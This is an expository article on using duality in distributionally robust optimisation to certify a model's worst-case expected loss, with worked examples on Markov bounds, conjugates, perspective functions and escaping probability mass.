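# Certifying worst-case model behaviour with the duality of distributionally robust optimisation

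## What is a worst-case certificate for a model?

Distributionally robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for problems whose outcome depends on a random quantity with a probability distribution that is not known exactly. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor ordering stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. It places the field between stochastic programming and robust optimisation. Stochastic programming, which dates from 1955, optimises the average outcome under one given distribution. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, uses no probabilities and plans for the worst value in a specified set. Distributionally robust optimisation optimises the average outcome under the worst distribution in a specified set of distributions.

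A worst-case certificate for a trained model is a finite list of numbers from which anyone can check that the model's expected loss stays at or below a stated value for every distribution in the set. The person checking does not have to trust whoever found the numbers or the software that produced them. Much of this literature is about finding a good decision. Certifying a model is a narrower problem, because the model is already fixed and the only question is how large its expected loss can become.

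### Why a test average is not a bound

Let z denote an input to the model (a prompt, an image, or a numerical summary of either) and g(z) the loss on that input, where a larger loss means worse behaviour. An evaluator usually draws a sample of inputs, runs the model on them and averages g. This average estimates the expected loss only under the distribution that produced the sample.

Suppose a model handles every English request correctly, with loss 0, and every Welsh request wrongly, with loss 1. A test set that is 1 per cent Welsh gives an average loss of 0.01, but a group of users who write in Welsh 40 per cent of the time will see an average loss of 0.40 from the same model. A bigger test set with the same mix would only estimate the 0.01 more precisely. The expected loss weights the loss on each input by how often that input occurs, so it depends on the population of inputs. Kuhn and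 colleagues note that exact knowledge of the distribution is an unrealistic assumption in many practical settings, and that decisions optimised for one distribution can be sensitive to errors in it.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

The remedy is to state which distributions count as possible and then bound the loss over all of them. The ambiguity set, written $\mathcal{P}$ here, is that set of distributions. The worst-case expectation is

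$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[g(z)],$$

where the supremum is the smallest number that no distribution in the set exceeds. (It may or may not be a value that some distribution reaches exactly.)

Three kinds of ambiguity set cover most uses. A moment set contains every distribution on a support S (the set of possible inputs) for which the expected values of chosen functions h stay within bounds μ. A transport ball contains every distribution obtained by moving the probability mass of a reference distribution, usually the data sample, at an average cost of at most ε. A divergence ball contains every re-weighting of the reference distribution whose divergence from it is at most ρ.

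The supremum looks hard to compute because describing a distribution can take many numbers. A distribution on two points takes one number, the probability of the first point, and a distribution on a thousand points takes 999. For distributions on an interval, no finite list of numbers is enough. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore describe the moment version as a problem with finitely many constraints and infinitely many decision variables.

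### Convexity and duality in plain words

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. It is concave if the segment never passes above the graph. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. A convex program minimises a convex function, or maximises a concave one, over a convex set. In such a program, a solution that no nearby point in the set improves on is the best overall, which is not true of optimisation in general.

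The search over distributions is an infinite-dimensional convex program whenever the ambiguity set is convex, however jagged the loss g is as a function of z. This is because the expected loss is linear in P. For example, if P is an equal mixture of two distributions, the expected loss under P is the average of the expected losses under those two distributions.

Duality pairs a maximisation like this one with a minimisation whose unknowns are multipliers, one for each constraint on the distribution. A feasible point in either problem is one that satisfies all of that problem's constraints. Weak duality, which always holds, means that the value of the minimisation is never below that of the maximisation. Strong duality means that the two values are equal, and it holds only under certain conditions.

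### The smallest case, worked in full

Suppose a harm score Z is never negative and has mean at most 0.1 over the inputs of interest, and we want to find the highest possible probability that Z ≥ 1. The support S is [0, ∞), the moment function is h(z) = z, and the bound on its mean is μ = 0.1. The loss g(z) is 1 when z ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that Z ≥ 1.

Now compare the step with the straight line z. Between 0 and 1 the step is 0 and the line is at least 0. From 1 onwards the step is 1 and the line is at least 1. The line therefore lies on or above the step everywhere on S, and taking expectations preserves the inequality:

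$$P(Z \ge 1) = \mathbb{E}_P[g(Z)] \le \mathbb{E}_P[Z] \le 0.1.$$

This argument never looked at a particular distribution, so it covers all of them at once.

The distribution that puts 10 per cent of its mass at 1 and 90 per cent at 0 has a mean of 0.1, so it belongs to the ambiguity set. It gives a score of 1 or more with probability exactly 0.1, so the worst case is at least 0.1. A distribution used in this way is called a witness. The line shows that the worst case is also at most 0.1, so it is exactly 0.1.

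This is Markov's inequality, which for a general threshold a bounds the probability by the mean divided by a. *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2013) treats it as the best possible bound given only the mean. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) reaches the same value by searching for a distribution that attains the bound. It is enough to consider distributions with mass p at a and the rest at 0, so the infinite-dimensional search reduces to maximising p subject to ap equalling the mean.

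The same two inequalities give a bound of α + 0.1β for any line α + βz with β ≥ 0 that stays on or above the step. The line z is the case α = 0, β = 1. Here are a few such lines.

| α | β | On or above the step? | α + 0.1β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | yes | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | yes | 0.145 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.9 | no (0.9 at z = 1) | 0.09 |

The dual problem is to find the line with the smallest bound, α + 0.1β. Because β is nonnegative, the line satisfies all of the infinitely many inequalities exactly when it is at least 0 at z = 0 and at least 1 at z = 1, which means α ≥ 0 and α + β ≥ 1. The second condition gives β ≥ 1 − α, so α + 0.1β ≥ 0.1 + 0.9α. Since α ≥ 0, the bound is at least 0.1, and it equals 0.1 when α = 0 and β = 1.

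The multiplier β is the rate at which the bound rises as the limit on the mean increases. Relaxing the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 raises the bound by β × 0.01, which here is 0.01. The line needs no recomputing because its validity does not depend on the limit.

One can also read the witness off the line. The distance between a certificate's bound and the expected loss under a distribution P splits into two parts,

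$$\alpha + \beta\mu - \mathbb{E}_P[g(Z)] = \mathbb{E}_P[\alpha + \beta Z - g(Z)] + \beta\,(\mu - \mathbb{E}_P[Z]),$$

and neither part can be negative. Both vanish only if P puts all its mass where the line touches the step and also uses up the whole allowance on the mean. The line z touches the step at 0 and at 1 and nowhere else. That forces the witness above, with 90 per cent at 0 and 10 per cent at 1, and no other distribution attains 0.1.

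### Where soundness comes from

Zhen and colleagues prove the general version for moment sets in a few lines. With several moment functions, α remains a single number and β becomes a list of nonnegative numbers, one per function. Suppose α + β·h(z) ≥ g(z) for every z in S. Then for every distribution P in the ambiguity set

$$\mathbb{E}_P[g(z)] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\alpha + \beta \cdot h(z)] \le \alpha + \beta \cdot \mu.$$

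The first step uses the pointwise inequality, and the second uses the moment bounds together with β ≥ 0. Neither step requires α and β to be optimal. This argument is weak duality, and it is enough to make a certificate sound. A solver that stops early, or a person who guesses, can therefore still produce a valid bound, as with the 0.145 line in the table. But α and β must be feasible. The line 0.9z is below the step at z = 1, and the witness shows that its apparent bound of 0.09 is false.

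A witness, by contrast, gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Placing 5 per cent of the mass at 2 and the rest at 0 also gives a mean of 0.1, but a probability of only 0.05. This distribution alone shows that the worst case is at least 0.05, but not how much higher it could be. A search over a fixed grid can also understate the worst case. With scores restricted to multiples of 0.3, the worst distribution puts its mass at 0 and 1.2 and gives about 0.083, below the true 0.1. A stress test that finds nothing alarming likewise provides only a lower bound, however many distributions it tries.

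Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, built their computations around this asymmetry. They used AI agents and numerical solvers to propose certificates for tail probabilities, then checked each one in exact arithmetic with a separate program that shares no code with the solvers. Rounding an optimal numerical solution often breaks it, because an optimal certificate equals the loss at some points and leaves no room there for rounding error. When that happened, they solved again for a bound weaker by a billionth, or by a millionth if that failed, and certified that one. This seems a very small loss of tightness for a bound that passes an exact check.

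Their problem also shows how further information changes the two halves. Suppose z has mean 0 and variance 1. The curve (2z + 1)²/25 is never negative and is at least 1 when z ≥ 2, so its expected value, 5/25 = 0.2, is an upper bound on the probability that z ≥ 2. The witness has mass 1/5 at 2 and 4/5 at −1/2. Equations fix the mean and variance here, so their multipliers may have either sign.

Adding a limit of 3 on the expected value of z⁴, the kurtosis, restricts how much mass can sit far out. The old witness has kurtosis 3.25, so it drops out of the ambiguity set. The old certificate remains valid, since a bound over a set also holds over any part of it, but it is no longer tight. A better certificate is (3z² − 1)²/121, which again is never negative and is at least 1 from z = 2 onwards. Its expected value is at most (27 − 6 + 1)/121 = 2/11, or about 0.182, and Li and colleagues give a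 three-point distribution that attains it. Enlarging the ambiguity set keeps witnesses valid but can make certificates fail, so anyone who reuses a certificate after loosening an assumption has to at least recompute its value.

### A bound for every input and a bound on an average

A more familiar guarantee bounds the loss on each input separately, requiring g(z) ≤ c for every z in S. It is the special case in which the ambiguity set contains every distribution on S. The worst-case expectation over all these distributions equals the supremum of g(z) over S, because an average of g can't exceed its supremum and a distribution can put all its mass on any single input. Kuhn and colleagues use this equivalence to recover classical robust optimisation.

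The per-input bound is useless for the harm score. A score of 5 is possible and the step function equals 1 there, so the best value of c is 1. The distributional bound is only 0.1 because the limit on the mean rules out distributions that concentrate on bad inputs.

The smaller bound is also a weaker guarantee. It is correct even though one input in ten fails outright in the witness distribution. It also doesn't cover an attacker who has found one harmful prompt and sends it repeatedly. If that prompt scores 1, the attacker's distribution has mean 1, so it lies outside the ambiguity set. The distributional guarantee is the informative one for rare failures that are tolerable in small numbers, provided there is some reason to believe that the limit on the mean holds in use. The per-input bound is necessary when even a single failure is unacceptable.

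The two are closer in their mathematics than in their meaning. The inequality that makes a distributional certificate valid can be rewritten as

$$g(z) - \beta \cdot h(z) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } S,$$

which is a per-input bound on an adjusted loss. In the harm-score example g(z) itself can only be bounded by 1, while g(z) − z never exceeds 0. To certify an average over infinitely many distributions, then, one has to certify a different function at every single input. For a step and a straight line a glance is enough. For general g and h there are infinitely many inputs to check, and Zhen and colleagues replace that check with finitely many convex constraints, using the conjugate functions of g and h.

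## What do conjugate and perspective functions do?

The conjugate of a function f gives, for each slope w, how low a line of that slope must sit to stay under the graph of f. The perspective of f is the rescaled function t f(x/t), where the scale t is a variable alongside x. Conjugates turn the requirement that g(z) − β·h(z) ≤ α for every input z into finitely many inequalities. Perspectives let a solver choose an input and its probability together while keeping the problem convex.

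### Functions with infinite values

Convex analysis allows a function to take the value +∞, mainly to express constraints. The indicator function δ_X of a set X is 0 on X and +∞ outside it, so minimising f + δ_X over all x is the same as minimising f over X. The domain of f is the set of x where f(x) < +∞. Its epigraph is the set of points on or above its graph, and f is convex exactly when its epigraph is a convex set.

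A function is proper if it never equals −∞ and is finite somewhere. A proper function is closed if its epigraph contains its boundary. For example, let f(x) = x for x > 0 and +∞ otherwise. This function is not closed, because the origin is on the boundary of its epigraph but not in the epigraph. Its infimum is 0, but no x attains it. Setting f(0) = 0 makes f closed and lets it attain its infimum. The function 1/x for x > 0, with +∞ elsewhere, is closed even though its domain excludes 0, because 1/x tends to +∞ as x approaches 0 and the epigraph therefore has no boundary points there.

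### Conjugates as supporting lines

The conjugate of f is

$$f^*(w) = \sup_x \{\, w \cdot x - f(x) \,\}.$$

Rearranged, this gives f(x) ≥ w·x − f*(w) for every x. The right-hand side is the highest line of slope w that never rises above f, and −f*(w) is the height at which that line crosses the vertical axis. If the line touches the graph, it is a supporting line. (With several variables, read "plane" for "line".)

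If f(x) = x² and w = 3, the difference 3x − x² is largest at x = 1.5, where it equals 2.25, so f*(3) = 2.25. The line 3x − 2.25 touches the parabola at x = 1.5 and lies below it everywhere else. For a general slope w, the maximum is at x = w/2, which gives f*(w) = w²/4.

For an affine function f(x) = a·x + b, the difference w·x − f(x) is (w − a)·x − b. Unless w = a, we can make this as large as we like by choosing x. So f*(a) = −b, and f* is +∞ at every other slope, because a line can stay below another line only if the two are parallel.

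The conjugate of a norm f(x) = ‖x‖ depends on the dual norm ‖w‖∗, which is the largest value of w·x over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1. It follows that w·x ≤ ‖w‖∗‖x‖. If ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1, then w·x − ‖x‖ is never positive and equals 0 at x = 0, so the conjugate is 0. If ‖w‖∗ > 1, then w·x exceeds ‖x‖ for some x, and scaling up that x makes the difference grow without limit, so the conjugate is infinite. In one dimension, the lines through the origin that never rise above |x| are those with slopes from −1 to 1.

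| f(x) | f*(w) |
|---|---|
| a·x + b | −b if w = a, otherwise +∞ |
| qx²/2, with q > 0 | w²/(2q) |
| ‖x‖ | 0 if ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1, otherwise +∞ |
| ‖x‖ʳ/r, with r > 1 | ‖w‖∗ˢ/s, where 1/r + 1/s = 1 |
| δ_X(x) | the supremum of w·x over x in X |

Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2023) prove the fourth row as a lemma in *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the revised version of their *Mathematical Foundations* paper. The proof follows the same pattern, using the dual norm to reduce the problem to a maximisation over the single number ‖x‖.

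The last row defines the support function of X, written δ*_X. When X is the interval from −1 to 1, the support function is |w|. The third row takes |x| back to the indicator of that interval, so here taking the conjugate twice returns the original function. The biconjugate f** is the upper envelope of all the lines w·x − f*(w). Kuhn and colleagues note that a convex function is closed if and only if it equals its biconjugate, so a closed convex function can be recovered from its supporting lines.

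Taking the conjugate twice does not recover a non-convex function. For example, the curve (x² − 1)² touches 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 and has a bump of height 1 between them. A line that stays under the whole curve cannot rise above 0 between those two points, so the biconjugate is 0 there. A method that works through conjugates therefore needs convex moment functions h, and a loss g that is concave or at least made up of concave pieces.

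### From "for every z" to "there is a y"

Suppose now that g is concave and h is convex, with β ≥ 0 fixed. We want to know whether g(z) ≤ α + βh(z) for every z. The left side is a hill and the right side is a bowl. If a straight line fits between them, the inequality holds everywhere at once, and two conjugates tell us whether a line of slope y fits:

$$(-g)^*(-y) + (\beta h)^*(y) \le \alpha .$$

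The definition of the conjugate, applied twice, shows why this is enough. For every z, the first term is at least g(z) − yz and the second is at least yz − βh(z). Adding these bounds cancels yz and leaves g(z) − βh(z) ≤ α. Finding a single y that meets the condition therefore proves the inequality for every z, and anyone given that y can check it.

Let g(z) = 3 − (z − 2)², h(z) = z² and β = 1. The two conjugates are

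$$(-g)^*(-y) = 3 - 2y + \frac{y^2}{4}, \qquad h^*(y) = \frac{y^2}{4},$$

so the condition is 3 − 2y + y²/2 ≤ α. The left side is smallest at y = 2, where it equals 1. The line is then 2z, and both gaps are squares: 2z − g(z) = (z − 1)² and (1 + z²) − 2z = (z − 1)². Choosing y = 1 instead gives 1.5, which is valid but looser, as with a poor multiplier in the Markov certificate.

Does a line always fit when the inequality is true? The relevant rule concerns the conjugate of a sum:

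$$(f_1 + f_2)^*(w) \;\le\; \inf_{w_1 + w_2 = w} \{\, f_1^*(w_1) + f_2^*(w_2) \,\}.$$

The two sides are equal, and some split of w attains the infimum, if the relative interiors of the two domains have a point in common. (The relative interior is the interior as seen from within the smallest flat space that contains the set. A line segment in the plane has one, namely the segment without its endpoints.)

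Zhen and colleagues show how badly the rule can fail otherwise. In the plane, let f₁ be the indicator of the line x₁ = 1 and f₂ the indicator of the line x₁ = −1. Their sum is +∞ everywhere, so its conjugate is −∞ everywhere. But for any w with a nonzero second coordinate, every split of w gives +∞, so the inequality still holds there but gives no useful bound.

### The perspective and why it is convex

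In a real search β is unknown too, so we need the conjugate of βh as a function of both y and β. For β > 0, taking β outside the supremum gives

$$(\beta h)^*(y) = \sup_z \{\, yz - \beta h(z) \,\} = \beta\, h^*(y/\beta).$$

With h(z) = z², this is y²/(4β). In general, the perspective of f is t f(x/t) as a function of both x and t. A solver needs it to be jointly convex in (x, t), which is stronger than convexity in each variable separately.

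Take two points (x₁, t₁) and (x₂, t₂) with positive scales and a weight θ between 0 and 1. Let (x, t) be their average with weights θ and 1 − θ. Then

$$\frac{x}{t} = \frac{\theta t_1}{t}\cdot\frac{x_1}{t_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)t_2}{t}\cdot\frac{x_2}{t_2},$$

and the two coefficients θt₁/t and (1 − θ)t₂/t add up to 1. Convexity of f bounds f(x/t) by the same weighted average of f(x₁/t₁) and f(x₂/t₂). Multiplying by t turns that bound into θ t₁f(x₁/t₁) + (1 − θ) t₂f(x₂/t₂), which is what joint convexity requires.

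Supporting lines give a second proof, and this one also settles what happens at t = 0. If f is proper, closed and convex, then f equals its biconjugate, so

$$t f(x/t) = \sup_{w} \{\, w \cdot x - t f^*(w) \,\},$$

where w ranges over the domain of f*. For each w the expression in braces is linear in (x, t), and a supremum of linear functions is always convex and closed. *Perspective Functions* (2016) puts the same fact in terms of sets: the perspective is the support function of the pairs (s, w) with s + f*(w) ≤ 0.

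### The value at t = 0

At t = 0 the formula t f(x/t) divides by zero, but the supremum above is still defined. It becomes the largest value of w·x over the domain of f*, which is the support function of that domain. Zhen and colleagues define the perspective at t = 0 this way. Kuhn and colleagues use the long-run slope of f in the direction x, which is the same number.

Other authors have used simpler rules. One takes the limit of t f(x/t) as t falls to 0 with x held fixed. Another assigns 0 at x = 0 and +∞ everywhere else. Zhen and colleagues give a counterexample to each. The third row below adds a function for which all the rules agree.

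| f | Closed value at t = 0 | Limit with x fixed | "0 at x = 0 only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| indicator of a point x₀ ≠ 0 | 0 at x = 0, else +∞ | +∞ everywhere | 0 at x = 0, else +∞ |
| absolute value of x | absolute value of x | absolute value of x | 0 at x = 0, else +∞ |
| x² | 0 at x = 0, else +∞ | 0 at x = 0, else +∞ | 0 at x = 0, else +∞ |

In the first row, the perspective for t > 0 is 0 when x = tx₀ and +∞ otherwise. The value stays 0 along x = tx₀ as t falls to 0, so a closed function must also be 0 at the origin. The fixed-x rule fails there because it keeps x at 0, and f(0) = +∞ makes t f(0) infinite for every positive t. In the second row, t|x/t| equals |x| for every positive t, but the other rule makes it jump to +∞ at t = 0. For convex functions that are finite on the half-line x ≥ 0 and continuous at 0, *Minimizers of one-dimensional regularization problems with linear and nonlinear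 total variation* (2026) proves that a finite slope at infinity is enough for a continuous extension to t = 0, where the value is the slope times x.

These cases are more ordinary than they look. The conjugate of h(z) = z is the indicator of the point 1, which is the first row with x₀ = 1. Setting the multiplier on a bound on the mean to β = 0 should remove the bound, so that its term contributes 0 at y = 0, but the fixed-x rule gives +∞.

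Similarly, |x| is the conjugate of the indicator of the interval from −1 to 1. If h is that indicator, z has to stay in the interval however small its multiplier is, so the correct term at β = 0 is |y|. The rule in the last column instead gives +∞ for every y other than 0. Either shortcut can exclude the best certificate while still allowing certificates arbitrarily close to it.

### The general problem and its dual

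The same steps work for any number of constraints. The general convex problem is to minimise f₀(x) subject to f_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m, where every function is proper, closed and convex. Zhen and colleagues write its dual as

$$\sup_{w,\;\beta \ge 0} \; -f_0^*(w_0) - \sum_{i=1}^m \beta_i f_i^*(w_i/\beta_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_m = 0 .$$

The derivation starts from the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint function to the objective at a price β_i ≥ 0:

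$$L(x, \beta) = f_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^m \beta_i f_i(x).$$

If x is feasible, every f_i(x) is at most 0, so L(x, β) ≤ f₀(x). The infimum of L over all x, feasible or not, is therefore a lower bound on the optimal value.

Minimising L is the same as maximising 0·x − L and changing the sign, so that infimum is minus the conjugate of f₀ + Σ β_i f_i at slope 0. The sum rule then replaces the conjugate of the sum with a sum of separate conjugates at slopes w₀, …, w_m that add up to 0. This can only overestimate the conjugate, which enters with a minus sign, so the result is still a lower bound.

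Finally, the earlier rule for multiples turns each (β_i f_i)*(w_i) with β_i > 0 into β_i f_i*(w_i/β_i). When β_i = 0, points outside the domain of f_i must remain excluded, so "0 times f_i" means the indicator function of that domain. Its conjugate is the domain's support function, which is also the value of the closed perspective of f_i* at β_i = 0. The closed perspective therefore gives the correct dual term in both cases.

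The derivation contains two inequalities, and either can be strict. Both become equalities if the problem has a Slater point, roughly a point that satisfies the nonlinear constraints with room to spare.

A small example is minimising f₀(x) = x² subject to 1 − x ≤ 0. The conjugate of f₀ is w²/4. The conjugate of 1 − x is −1 at slope −1 and +∞ elsewhere, which forces w₁ = −β and hence w₀ = β. The dual problem is to maximise β − β²/4. At β = 2 this equals 1, the true minimum, attained at x = 1. At β = 1 it equals 0.75, a valid lower bound slightly below the minimum.

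For a certificate, the function to minimise is βh(z) − g(z), and the constraints f_i ≤ 0 describe the support S. Negating a lower bound on that minimum gives the α we need, an upper bound on the largest value of g − βh over S. Zhen and colleagues point out that many basic functions have closed-form conjugates, with rules for combining them, so software could often write out the dual automatically.

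### Choosing a probability and a location together

The search for a witness, like the certificate, needs the perspective function. An atom, which is a probability p placed at a single point z, adds p·g(z) to the expected loss. If p and z are both variables, this product is in general neither convex nor concave, even for the simple loss g(z) = z.

An atom with p = 0.1 at z = 4 adds 0.4 to the expected loss, and one with p = 0.5 at z = 0 adds 0, so the average is 0.2. The midpoint, p = 0.3 at z = 2, adds 0.6, which is above that average. If the two atoms swap locations, they add 0 and 2, with an average of 1. The midpoint still adds 0.6, which is now below the average. A solver that climbs uphill on a function like this is not guaranteed to reach the highest point.

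The remedy is to replace the location by the product v = p·z, the amount that the atom contributes to the mean. The location is then z = v/p, and the contribution to the expected loss becomes

$$p \cdot g(z) = p\, g(v/p),$$

the perspective of g. It is jointly concave in (p, v) whenever g is concave, because it is minus the convex perspective of −g. For g(z) = z it is simply v. For the capped loss g(z) = min(z, 1) it is min(v, p). Constraints convert in the same way: a convex moment function gives the convex term p h(v/p), and a support condition c(z) ≤ 0 becomes p c(v/p) ≤ 0.

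In the new variables, the first pair of atoms is (0.1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0). Their midpoint is (0.3, 0.2), an atom at z = 2/3. This is the average of their locations weighted by mass, whereas the earlier attempt used the unweighted average of 2. The midpoint atom contributes 0.2, exactly the average of the original two contributions.

Zhen and colleagues called this substitution the "perspectivication trick" in the first version of their paper. They credit Gorissen and co-workers with proving in 2014 that it is exact for robust linear programs with bounded uncertainty sets, and Gorissen and den Hertog with proving the nonlinear case a year later. Zhen and colleagues add the case of unbounded sets, where p = 0 needs careful treatment.

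### Mass that escapes to infinity

When p = 0, v/p no longer gives a location. If v is also 0, the atom is unused, and the closed perspective correctly gives it a contribution of 0. The closed problem may also allow p = 0 with v ≠ 0. No atom corresponds to this case, which represents a sequence of atoms whose mass shrinks to 0 as their location goes to infinity, with mass times location staying at v.

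The harm score in the Markov example is never negative and has mean at most 0.1. Suppose the loss is now the excess over 1, so that g(z) is z − 1 when z ≥ 1 and 0 below that. A distribution with mass p at 0.1/p and the rest at 0 always has mean 0.1.

| p | Location 0.1/p | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.099 |

The expected loss is 0.1 − p, which approaches 0.1 but never reaches it. No other distribution reaches 0.1 either, since the excess over 1 is strictly smaller than the score whenever the score is positive. On the piece z − 1 the perspective is v − p, which equals 0.1 at p = 0, v = 0.1, so the finite problem attains a value that the distributions only approach. The line z lies above this loss, so 0.1 is also a correct upper bound. Any actual witness has a slightly smaller expected loss, such as the 0.099 in the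 last row.

The effect of escaping mass depends on how fast the loss and the constraints grow. Under the capped loss min(z, 1), it adds min(0.1, 0) = 0. A limit on the mean of z² excludes it, because mass 1/n at 0.1n has a second moment of 0.01n, which grows without bound. Accordingly, the perspective v²/p is +∞ at v = 0.1 and p = 0. The support S can also exclude escaping mass. Zhen and colleagues show that the constraints allow p = 0 with a nonzero v only if v is a recession direction of S, meaning that one can start at any point of S and move in direction v forever without leaving S. A bounded support has no nonzero recession direction, so it allows no escaping mass.

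The escape is therefore impossible for a harm score with a fixed maximum once S includes that maximum. When a solver returns p = 0 with v far from 0, the stated support often allows inputs larger than any the model could receive.

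## How does a search over all distributions become two finite convex programs?

Suppose that all we know about the inputs is their support S and limits on J moments. The worst-case expectation is then

$$W = \sup_{P} \{\, \mathbb{E}_P[g(Z)] \;:\; P(Z \in S) = 1,\;\; \mathbb{E}_P[h_j(Z)] \le \mu_j \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,J \,\}.$$

Duality replaces the unknown distribution with J + 1 multipliers, but it leaves one inequality to check for every input in S. Conjugates reduce these to finitely many inequalities, which gives the upper-bound program. The worst-case-distribution program instead searches for the distribution itself. A few atoms are enough, by an averaging argument, and the substitution v = p·z makes the search for them convex.

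### Which losses and constraints qualify

Zhen and colleagues describe S by convex constraints c_ℓ(z) ≤ 0, for ℓ = 1, …, L, and require every moment function h_j to be convex. The loss is the largest of I concave pieces:

$$g(z) = \max\{g_1(z), \dots, g_I(z)\}.$$

The functions c_ℓ, h_j and −g_i must also be proper and closed. A piece may equal −∞ on part of S, so the step function in the Markov example qualifies. One of its pieces is 0 everywhere, and the other is 1 for z ≥ 1 and −∞ for z < 1.

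A tent-shaped peak is concave, so it counts as a single piece even though it has two straight sides. Both programs grow in proportion to the number of pieces, I, so a jagged loss makes them larger, but they remain convex.

Every continuous piecewise affine function has this form, and such functions can approximate any continuous loss on a closed, bounded set as closely as we like. For a certificate, though, the approximation must lie on or above the true loss. For example, the loss z² on the interval from 0 to 1 is the maximum of its infinitely many tangents. The maximum of only finitely many tangents falls below z² in places, so an upper bound on it may not hold for z². Chords avoid this problem because they lie on or above the parabola between their endpoints. Joining the points of the parabola at n + 1 evenly spaced inputs gives n affine pieces whose maximum exceeds z² by at most 1/(4n²),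 so using ten pieces adds at most 0.0025 to the worst case.

Because h must be convex, we can fix only some expectations exactly. The equation E[h(Z)] = μ takes two inequalities, one with h and one with −h, and both functions are convex only if h is affine. We can therefore fix a mean, but only set an upper bound on a second moment. Kuhn and colleagues handle fixed second moments with the S-lemma, which applies when a quadratic function must be nonnegative wherever another quadratic is at most 0. Neither quadratic needs to be convex. The lemma replaces infinitely many inequalities with one multiplier and the condition that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

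The rest of the derivation uses an example in which Z is real-valued, with mean 0 and second moment at most 1. The loss is max(0, z − 1), whose two pieces are 0 and z − 1. Z could be the demand for a product minus its average, as in Scarf's newsvendor setting. If the seller stocks one unit more than the average demand, the loss is the unmet demand.

### Trading the distribution for multipliers

Treat P as a nonnegative measure whose total mass happens to be 1. Attach a multiplier α to the total mass and a multiplier β_j ≥ 0 to each moment limit. The Lagrangian is

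$$\alpha + \beta\cdot\mu + \int_S \big( g(z) - \alpha - \beta\cdot h(z) \big)\, dP(z),$$

and we maximise it over all nonnegative measures, with no other constraint. If the bracket is positive at even one input, piling more and more mass on that input sends the integral to +∞. If the bracket is nowhere positive, the best choice is no mass at all, and the integral is 0. Only multipliers of the second kind give a useful bound, so the dual problem is

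$$D = \inf_{\alpha,\;\beta \ge 0} \{\, \alpha + \beta\cdot\mu \;:\; \alpha + \beta\cdot h(z) \ge g(z) \text{ for all } z \in S \,\}.$$

The sign of α is free because the total mass must equal 1 exactly.

Kuhn and colleagues derive the same dual from how the worst case W depends on the limits μ. Mixing two distributions in equal parts averages their moments and their expected losses, so W is concave in μ. Every feasible pair (α, β) describes a plane, α + β·μ, that lies on or above the graph of W for every μ. Solving the dual finds the plane that is lowest at the given limits.

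In the example, the dual problem is to minimise the bound α + a over all parabolas α + bz + az² that lie on or above both 0 and z − 1 for every real z. The coefficient b may have either sign because the mean is fixed at 0, while a must be nonnegative.

### The upper-bound program

A number is at least as large as a maximum exactly when it is at least as large as each of the pieces. The dual constraint therefore splits into I separate conditions,

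$$\sup_{z \in S} \{\, g_i(z) - \beta\cdot h(z) \,\} \le \alpha \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,I.$$

For fixed β, each supremum maximises a concave function over a convex set. This requires the split because g itself is usually not concave.

Each of these problems has a conjugate dual, a minimisation over one slope for every function involved. Write y_i for the slope that belongs to −g_i, y_ij for the one that belongs to β_j h_j, and w_iℓ for the one that belongs to c_ℓ, which also has a multiplier ν_iℓ. Any choice of slopes gives an upper bound on the supremum, so it is enough that one choice gives a bound of α or less. We can then hand the slopes to the outer minimisation as additional variables:

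$$\begin{aligned}
U = \inf \;\; & \alpha + \beta\cdot\mu \\
\text{subject to} \;\; & (-g_i)^*(y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^J \beta_j h_j^*(y_{ij}/\beta_j) + \sum_{\ell=1}^L \nu_{i\ell}\, c_\ell^*(w_{i\ell}/\nu_{i\ell}) \le \alpha, \\
& y_i + \sum_{j=1}^J y_{ij} + \sum_{\ell=1}^L w_{i\ell} = 0 \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,I, \\
& \beta \ge 0, \;\; \nu \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

This is the upper-bound program. It is convex because conjugates are convex and perspectives are jointly convex in the slope and the multiplier. The pieces share α and β, but each has its own slopes.

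As with one loss and one moment function, a feasible point is a certificate because adding the bounds from the conjugates cancels the slopes. The only new terms, −ν_iℓ c_ℓ(z), are nonnegative on S, so dropping them leaves α ≥ g_i(z) − β·h(z). If β_j = 0, this inequality holds only where h_j is finite, which is sufficient because no distribution in the ambiguity set puts mass where h_j is infinite.

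With d-dimensional inputs, the program has J + 1 variables for α and β, plus d(1 + J + L) + L for each piece. With d = 10, 5 pieces, J = 2 moments and L = 3 support constraints, it has 318 variables.

### Solving the example from above

In the example most of the slopes have only one possible value. The piece 0 allows only slope 0, and the moment function z with multiplier b allows only slope b. The slopes must cancel, so the term az² has to take slope −b, and its conjugate at that slope is b²/(4a). For the piece z − 1, the function 1 − z allows only slope −1, where its conjugate is −1. The slope left for az² is then 1 − b. The two constraints are

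$$\frac{b^2}{4a} \le \alpha, \qquad \frac{(1-b)^2}{4a} - 1 \le \alpha .$$

Values of a above 1/4 are no use, because α cannot be negative and the bound would exceed 0.25. For smaller a, raising b from 0 towards 1 makes the first expression grow and the second shrink, so α is smallest where they are equal. This happens at b = 1/2 − 2a. Substituting gives

$$\alpha + a = \frac{1}{16a} + 2a - \frac12 ,$$

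which is smallest at a = 1/(4√2), or about 0.1768. The bound there is (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.2071, and the other multipliers are b ≈ 0.1464 and α ≈ 0.0303.

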